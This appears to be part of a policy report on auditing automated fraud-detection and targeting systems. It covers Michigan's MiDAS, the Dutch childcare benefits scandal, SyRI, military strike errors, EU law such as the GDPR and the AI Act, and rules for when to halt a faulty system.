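| Video from drones, cameras and phones | Movements, clothing, whether the person carried a weapon | Often starts only once someone is suspicious, and the unit may hold it |
| Hospital and morgue records | Name, age, sex, wounds | Miss bodies that nobody recovered, and seldom show who was a fighter |
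| Family, employer and neighbours | Job, reason for the journey | May hide membership of an armed group |
| The armed group's own death notices | Membership | May be late, incomplete or inflated |

Hospital records can miss many deaths. Michael Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 randomly chosen households in Gaza around the start of 2025 and estimated about 75,000 violent deaths, while the health ministry had recorded about 46,000.

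Video and interviews overturned the US military's identification of a target in Kabul. On 29 August 2021 the military followed a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile, believing that the driver was moving explosives for Islamic State. People, rather than software, had made that identification. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike righteous. New York Times reporters interviewed the driver's colleagues and relatives and obtained security camera footage from the aid organisation where he worked, which showed him filling containers with water. On 17 September the Pentagon acknowledged that all ten people killed were civilians, seven of them children.

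Israeli soldiers killed 15 emergency and aid workers in Rafah on 23 March 2025. The military first said that vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. A video from a dead medic's phone showed marked ambulances with their lights on. The military then corrected its account, admitted professional failures and dismissed a deputy commander. It also said that six of the dead were Hamas members, without publishing evidence, and the Palestinian Red Crescent rejected the military's findings. Even if six were Hamas members, labeling them after the shooting can't show what the soldiers knew when they fired.

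Both inquiries began because reporters or families had reason to doubt the official story, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. For their 2017 article *The Uncounted*, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal got closer to a proper sample by visiting the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, whether or not anyone had complained. They found that one in five of the American-led coalition's strikes had killed a civilian, compared with one in 157 by the coalition's own count. The one-in-five figure includes bystanders as well as people mistaken for fighters, and it covers only towns that Islamic State had held.

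Where soldiers shoot people who enter a zone, the auditor should list every death, with its time and place, from both the unit's logs and local hospital records, since some deaths will appear in only one. The auditor can examine every death if there are 40, but if there are 2,000, a random sample of 200 is enough, examined with an investigator from outside the chain of command. Anyone who cannot be identified stays "unknown" in the published figures.

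### Wasted effort and security

Every year DWP draws a random sample of claims, asks the claimants for evidence such as bank details and tenancy agreements, and works out whether each award is right. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* puts the sample at about 12,900 claims, or 0.05 percent of the total. The benefits sampled the following year made up 91 percent of spending. Owners object that staff who investigate people at random could be pursuing likely cheats, but even if each review took ten hours, 12,900 of them would occupy only about 80 full-time staff, and DWP plans to deploy up to 3,000 extra people in its counter-fraud teams. DWP needs the sample to know whether those extra people are reducing fraud.

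The sample can be criticised because DWP's own staff carry it out and its definition of fraud requires only a suspicion of fraudulent intent. But the National Audit Office examines the method and publishes its disagreements, while a targeted programme gets no equivalent outside review.

Random checks burden innocent people, and that burden deserves more weight than the staff time the checks take. The auditor can use existing records before contacting anyone and should keep payments running during the review. Nobody should be penalized merely for failing to reply.

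The security objection is weaker for most systems. Checking unflagged entrants adds scrutiny where there was none, and flagged entrants can be audited after the response. Auditing is harder when the response destroys the evidence. For example, a shop that blocks a card payment never finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. The payments company Stripe has described letting a small random share of such payments through to find out. If a company blocks 1,000 payments a day, averaging $50, and releases 20 of them, it loses at most $1,000 a day and gets a sound estimate of how often it turns away honest customers.

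Because nobody should let a suspected missile through to gather statistics, auditors of missile defenses have to rely on recorded sensor data, exercises and investigations of every engagement.

Owners also fear that publishing results will help adversaries. DWP withheld 17 fields of its register entry for that reason, and some of them, such as the exact inputs, might well help a fraudster. Publishing the hostile share wouldn't, because knowing that 30 percent of flags are wrong doesn't help anyone avoid being flagged. An owner with real secrets can show the files to an auditor with a security clearance, and publish only the number of cases sampled and how many the reviewers found hostile, innocent or undecided.

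## Giving people a way to contest and deciding when to stop

An owner can use an audit to estimate how many innocent people the system has flagged, but most of those people are not in the audit's sample. They still have the debt, the locked account or the fraud record, and they need a way to contest it. The owner also needs a rule for when to stop the system, because appeals correct one case at a time while a faulty detector keeps flagging people.

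### What a wrongly flagged person needs

| Element | How an auditor can test it |
|---|---|
| Notice that arrives and makes sense | Count returned letters and unopened messages, and ask ten recipients what they think they have to do |
| Reasons | Check whether an innocent person could tell from the notice which fact is wrong |
| A person with power to reverse the decision | Count reversals, and look at what evidence the reviewer had that the system lacked |
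| No penalty while the case is open | Look for money taken between the first notice and the final decision |
| Burden of proof on the accuser | Read what the file contains when the accused has said nothing |
| Removal of the flag wherever it went | Clear a test flag and search for it a month later in every system that received a copy |

A weakness in any early element limits what the later ones can do. Suppose 90 percent of innocent people receive the notice, 80 percent of those understand it, 70 percent of those reply in time, and reviewers clear 90 percent of those who reply. Then only about 45 percent of innocent people are cleared (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). Perfect reviewers would raise this to just over 50 percent, because about half of innocent people never reach them.

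The outcome for the other half depends on who has the burden of proof. If the agency treats silence as guilt, it finds everyone who drops out of the process guilty. If it has to prove its case with evidence beyond the flag, a person who never opened the letter is safe unless that evidence is also wrong. An owner who can fix only one element at first should therefore fix the burden of proof.

The same calculation shows why a low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system is accurate.

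### How Michigan's claimants got stuck

MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud software, cost $47 million and replaced a thirty-year-old computer system. Gilman reports that the agency laid off a third of its staff when it adopted MiDAS, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. That left few experienced investigators to examine accusations as they multiplied.

Much of the best-known account of what happened next comes from a 2019 federal appeals ruling, which relied on what the plaintiffs alleged because the judges were deciding whether the case could go ahead. By that account, the agency posted its questionnaire to online accounts that many people no longer used, and sent no email or letter to alert them. The later district court record shows that the agency did send some questionnaires on paper. The letters demanding repayment gave no factual basis for the finding. Claimants had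 thirty days to appeal, but the vast majority learned of the finding after the deadline, and the agency left over 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered.

Even claimants who had sent in proof could lose. Gilman describes how the records that the agency moved from the old system contained errors, and how recent paper documents never reached the new one.

Claimants who reached a hearing found judges openly scornful of the agency. One wrote that its evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". According to a newspaper report that Gilman cites, agency managers complained repeatedly to a top official of the hearing system, who then pressured the judges who had been too critical. A hearing protects people less if the agency accusing them can influence the judge in this way.

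Gilman gives the number of accusations as more than 40,000 in the 2026 article and roughly 48,000 in an earlier column. The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press. The review that found 93 percent of some 22,000 findings wrong came the next year.

#### The 2022 ruling and the money

Three benefit recipients sued the agency in 2015 for taking their money without due process, the constitutional requirement that the government follow fair procedures before taking someone's property or liberty. According to Michigan Public (2022), the state argued that no specific law allowed people to sue the government over this.

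The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* on 26 July 2022. The vote was 4 to 3, and the court had never before held that people could win damages for violations of the state constitution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The ruling allows such damages only where state law offers no other remedy. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that a right nobody can enforce is "a mere hope". The justices did not decide whether the agency had broken the constitution, and sent the case back to a lower court.

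Bloomberg Law reported that about 40,000 people could now sue, but this was too high for this case. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the same court had ruled in 2019 that the class could include only people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, by which time MiDAS had been running for 17 months.

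Gilman lists what the various claims produced.

| Route | Who it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds in 2017 | Some of the people wrongly accused | $20.8 million |
| Bauserman settlement | People whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015 | $20 million |
| Cahoo settlements | Four plaintiffs, from two of the contractors behind MiDAS | $180,000 |
| Saunders settlement | People who had to repay before their appeals had ended | $55 million, still awaiting approval in April 2025 |

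The largest sum is for the failure an agency could most easily have avoided, by waiting for the appeal. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A 2017 law required human involvement in fraud findings, and a separate settlement that year had already committed the agency to human review of every allegation. Claimants have since gone back to court, alleging that the agency broke that settlement.

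None of this removed the accusation from every place it had been recorded. People told reporters that a fraud finding showed up in employers' background checks, and an employer who has already rejected an applicant has no reason to check again.

### The Dutch recovery rule and the risk model

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to help choose whom to check, but a legal rule set the consequences of failing a check. The faults in the model and the rule need different remedies.

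The benefit covers part of a family's daycare bill, up to 90 percent for those on low incomes, and the parents pay the rest. The authority paid in advance and checked later. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, or if a document was missing, the authority treated them as entitled to nothing for the year and reclaimed everything it had paid.

Suppose daycare costs €12,000 a year, the state pays €10,000, and the parents have proof of paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate rule would cover five-sixths of the €11,500 in proven costs, so the parents would owe about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would owe the full €10,000. The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it considered to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

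The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents could therefore receive the letter, understand it, appeal in time, reach an independent judge and still lose everything over a missing receipt. So an auditor needs to check both that an appeal exists and that the reviewer has the power to make the consequence fit the mistake.

From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning risk model to score applications and passed the highest-scoring ones to staff. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, which Gilman cites, found that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. Gilman also cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times more likely to be identified for fraud. The Dutch data protection authority later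 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

But switching off the model would not have helped the many parents who came under suspicion without one. When investigators distrusted a childminding agency, they stopped payments to its customers as a group, and in 2017 the national ombudsman condemned the treatment of 232 families in one such case.

In 2019, some parents who asked for reasons received their files with page after page blacked out. The tax authority also kept a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters, who could not ask to be removed because they had no way of knowing they were listed.

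The government promised a flat €30,000 to each recognised victim, with a separate procedure for larger losses, and resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Gilman puts the number of accused parents at up to 30,000, but nearly 70,000 applied for redress, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Gilman reports delays in paying them, and wrote in 2026 that some people harmed by systems of this kind were still waiting. An agency that never recorded proper reasons for its decisions has to reconstruct them case by case before it can identify the people it wronged.

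### What the law offers

#### Due process in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required agencies to offer a hearing before cutting off welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed them to offer less process when less is at stake. Judges now weigh the burden on the government against what the person could lose, the risk of a wrong decision, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk. An owner who has measured the hostile share already has good evidence about the risk of a wrong decision.

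Gilman considers hearings vital but insufficient. A hearing can correct one decision without changing the software that made it. Due process binds only governments, but private vendors do much of the screening. Hearings can also go wrong when no computer is involved. In a Colorado study of food stamp cases, judges accepted a claimant's signature on a complicated sixteen-page application as clear and convincing evidence of intent to defraud.

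#### The SyRI judgment

Gilman (2020) pointed out in *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* that European claimants have stronger protection. A Dutch court had already halted System Risk Indication (SyRI), a fraud detection system that combined data from many government bodies to list people worth investigating.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how the system reached its results. The state said SyRI used a simple decision tree and no deep learning, but the judges could not verify this. The government did not automatically tell people they were on the list, although being listed could lead to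 an investigation.

The judges treated being listed as a serious effect on a person's private life, even before any investigator had acted. An owner therefore can't avoid the question by arguing that a flag has no effect until someone acts on it. The state did not appeal.

#### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that include suitable safeguards. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the result.

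The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could add an employee who approves everything and argue that a person had decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as an automated decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a formula alone is not enough.

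Article 22 is not limited to machine learning, so it would cover if-then rules like Michigan's. The European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025, so owners should check the current text.

#### Benefit screening under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who may receive or keep essential benefits and who must repay them. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, covers the most common design, in which software flags applications that look fraudulent and a caseworker then takes over. The Commission classes this as high-risk because being flagged can already mean delay, suspension or refusal.

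Banks are treated differently because the Act exempts fraud detection from its rules on credit scoring. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Commission reads this exemption narrowly and does not extend it to money-laundering checks. The Commission presented this view in draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

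Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but on 8 July the European Union adopted an amending regulation that moved the date for benefit screening to 2 December 2027, saying that the technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Public authorities with systems already in use by the new date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design earlier.

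From December 2027, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (Springlex, 2024) will require the authority using such a system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. This is close to the third element in the table, a person with power to reverse the decision.

The Act also lets a person whom a decision significantly harms ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough to challenge the decision with. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reads Article 86 as a fallback for people who have no equivalent right under the GDPR. The amending regulation did not postpone Article 86 itself,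 but it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that claimants can get much from the article before December 2027.

Neither law assigns the burden of proof or requires an agency to leave a person's money alone while the case is open. Those protections have to come from national benefit law or from the owner.

The Act may not cover simple systems. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which probably describes MiDAS and Robodebt's averaging. But the amending regulation lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI that outside inspectors may have to assess, so the boundary is unclear. An agency could have fewer duties if it used a cruder method, and MiDAS and Robodebt, two of the worst cases on record, both used very crude ones.

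The Act's largest gap is deliberate. It does not apply to AI marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the lawmakers' reason, which is that public international law suits those uses better. Because of the word "exclusively", a counter-drone system that an army lends to border police would come under the Act when the police use it.

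### Support first, and the case for fast blocking

Gilman thinks legal remedies come too late and wants to replace what the article calls the "fraud-first presumption" with a presumption that claimants need support. Under the first proposal, agencies would not call an overpayment "fraud" until a human adjudicator had found, on the balance of the evidence, that the person acted with intent. In Michigan, that rule would have prevented a "discrepancy" from being relabeled "misrepresentation" without that finding.

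Other proposals aim to prevent the mismatches with simpler eligibility rules, plainer forms, and laws drafted so that computers can apply them directly. Gilman cites an audit of one state's screening tool for five benefit programmes, which found major coding errors that violated the law's requirements. Claimants would also help choose what gets a claim flagged. Some states treat several claims from one address as suspicious, which flags large families who live together and people who give a homeless shelter as their address.

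Under the remaining proposals, claimants would no longer be the only ones to bear the consequences when a system fails. Agencies would have to test systems before use, publish error rates, accusations and appeal results, and have human staff make the final decision in every case. Vendors would pay a penalty when accusations had no merit. Gilman argues that a vendor can currently sell a faulty system and still win the next contract. Claimants could also sue to enforce written standards of accuracy and fairness.

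The reply is that organised thieves will have taken the money before a hearing can be held. Much of the evidence comes from Gilman. During the pandemic, criminal groups abroad hired low-paid teams to file false claims in bulk, and thousands of people in online forums traded advice on which American states were still paying. Only about one percent of identity thefts end in a conviction, so a state that pays first will rarely recover the money or deter the next thief. Too much caution about accusing people can also do damage. Reports on the Minnesota thefts partly blamed officials who failed to follow up complaints because they feared being sued.

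Much of the disagreement disappears once agencies separate responding to a claim from accusing a person. Suppose a state receives 10,000 claims in a week, and thieves filed 1,500 of them under stolen names. Each claim would pay $4,000 in the first month. A detector that catches 90 percent of the false claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones will flag 1,350 false claims and 425 genuine ones. If the state pauses all 1,775 for a three-day identity check, it can save $5.4 million, while 425 honest people wait three days.

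If the state instead sends a fraud finding to everyone flagged, it will accuse the wrong person every time, because the 425 are honest and the other 1,350 letters go to people whose names the thieves used. Fast blocking is a good response to this kind of theft, but it does not justify presuming the named claimant guilty.

The case for speed also depends on how much theft there is. In 2025 the staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency claimed that 40 percent of Social Security claims made by telephone were fraudulent. The Social Security Administration began checking telephone claims with AI, which delayed processing by three days, and found two out of 110,000 with a high probability of fraud. If every claim waited those three days, the delays totaled 330,000 days for two suspicious cases. The agency dropped the delay but kept the checks.

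### Contesting a weapon

A person flagged by a weapon cannot file an appeal, so any way to contest the decision has to work before the weapon hits and take a form that the weapon or its operator can recognise.

The law of war requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning gives people a chance to contest being treated as hostile only if they can receive it, do what it asks, and have their answer heard. The pilots of the Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 could not receive most of the warnings the American ship sent. An auditor can test this in an exercise by asking the crew of a fishing boat or airliner to receive the warning on their ordinary equipment and act on it.

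Surrender also works only if someone notices it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship, and the sailors watching its video understood that they were surrendering. Ukraine has published instructions for Russian soldiers who want to surrender to a drone. Both cases depend on a person watching the video. A munition that matches radar pulses or the outline of a vehicle can't recognize a white cloth, so the commander has to keep it away from places where people may try to surrender.

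Recall is the last chance to act on new information. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but they cannot do so if no order can reach the weapon. This is one reason the ICRC wants supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon. The useful figure is the latest moment at which a stop order still works. If a munition takes 20 seconds to dive and an order takes 15 seconds to reach it, the crew has five seconds from the start of the dive to notice a mistake and send the order.

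Compensation comes after all these have failed. In 1996, eight years after the airliner was shot down, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim, without admitting legal liability. Families may also want the record corrected, especially where a unit has counted a dead relative as a fighter. They need to be able to send evidence to somebody outside that unit, and they need the military to change its published count when the evidence is good.

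### Rules for stopping

Gilman argues that by 2014 the hearings had produced more than enough cases to alert Michigan's agency, but the agency "dug in its heels". Officials who have bought and defended a system will usually find a reason to wait for more data. Agencies should decide what would count as failure before the system starts, when nobody has results to defend.

If Michigan made its 40,000 accusations at a steady rate over 22 months, it made about 1,800 a month. Suppose the agency had promised to investigate 50 random findings in the first three months and to stop if fewer than 45 were correct. If 7 percent of findings were correct, as in the later review, the agency would have found three or four correct ones in its sample. Stopping then would have prevented more than 34,000 accusations.

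| Rule | Example of a limit | What the owner does when the system reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile share | A random sample can no longer show that enough flags are right for the response in use | Move to a milder response |
| Backlog | More open cases than reviewers can clear in the promised time | Impose no new restrictions, and let the oldest ones lapse |
| Drift alarm | The running total reaches its limit, or known cases give new results | Move to a milder response until a fresh sample is complete |
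| Early scale | The first 200 penalties | Impose no more until outside reviewers have checked all 200 |

The first rule has to specify whether a system keeps running when its audit is inconclusive. Suppose a response requires at least 50 percent of flags to be right, and investigators find that 55 in a sample of 100 were. With a margin of error of about 10 points, the true share could be anywhere from 45 to 65 percent. If the response is locking accounts or withholding money, the system's owner should have to show that the whole range is above 50 percent, so this system fails. For a ship's missile defence, a missed attack is much worse than a wasted shot, so it is reasonable to keep automatic mode on until the whole range is below the required share.

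The limit for the backlog follows from the waiting time the owner has promised. If reviewers close 300 cases a week and nobody is supposed to wait more than two weeks, the limit is 600 cases. A system that flags 500 people a week adds 200 cases to the backlog each week and reaches the limit in three weeks. Without the limit, someone flagged after ten weeks would wait nearly seven weeks for a review. An owner under pressure may try to clear the backlog by approving cases faster, so the auditor should check whether the share of reversals falls as the backlog grows.

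Stopping rules can also stop a system that works. If a system is right 80 percent of the time and 20 of its flags are sampled each week, a rule that halts it whenever nine or more of the people in the sample are innocent would have about a 40 percent chance of halting it needlessly in a given year. Owners who start with a rule this crude tend to learn to ignore it. The cumulative sum described earlier would cause a needless halt about once every eleven years and still catch a real fall in accuracy within weeks.

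### Who can halt it

The person who can stop the system should not depend on the money it brings in or saves. In Michigan, the agency that collected the penalties also decided whether to keep imposing them, and outsiders had to make it stop. Courts are a poor substitute because they are slow. The SyRI judgment came more than five years after the Dutch parliament passed the law authorizing the system.

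One workable arrangement lets any operator pause the system at once if something is plainly wrong. An official outside the programme, such as an internal auditor or a safety officer, can halt it for 14 days without anyone's consent. Halting should be easier than restarting, so only the person who signed the original approval can restart the system, in writing and with evidence that the fault has gone. The 24-hour override for senior officers during an attack can also cover halts.

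The contract also has to let the agency stop using the system. Gilman recommends that agencies reserve the right to cancel a system that misses clear benchmarks without paying a penalty, because an official who would have to explain a large cancellation fee has a strong reason to keep the system for another quarter. From December 2027, the AI Act will require authorities using a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

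Halting the system doesn't resolve the accusations it has already made, so the stopping rule should also require the owner to suspend collection in every open case the same day, re-examine closed cases back to the last sample that met the standard, and tell everyone who received a copy of the flag that it is in doubt. In Michigan, that re-examination would have gone back to the first month.
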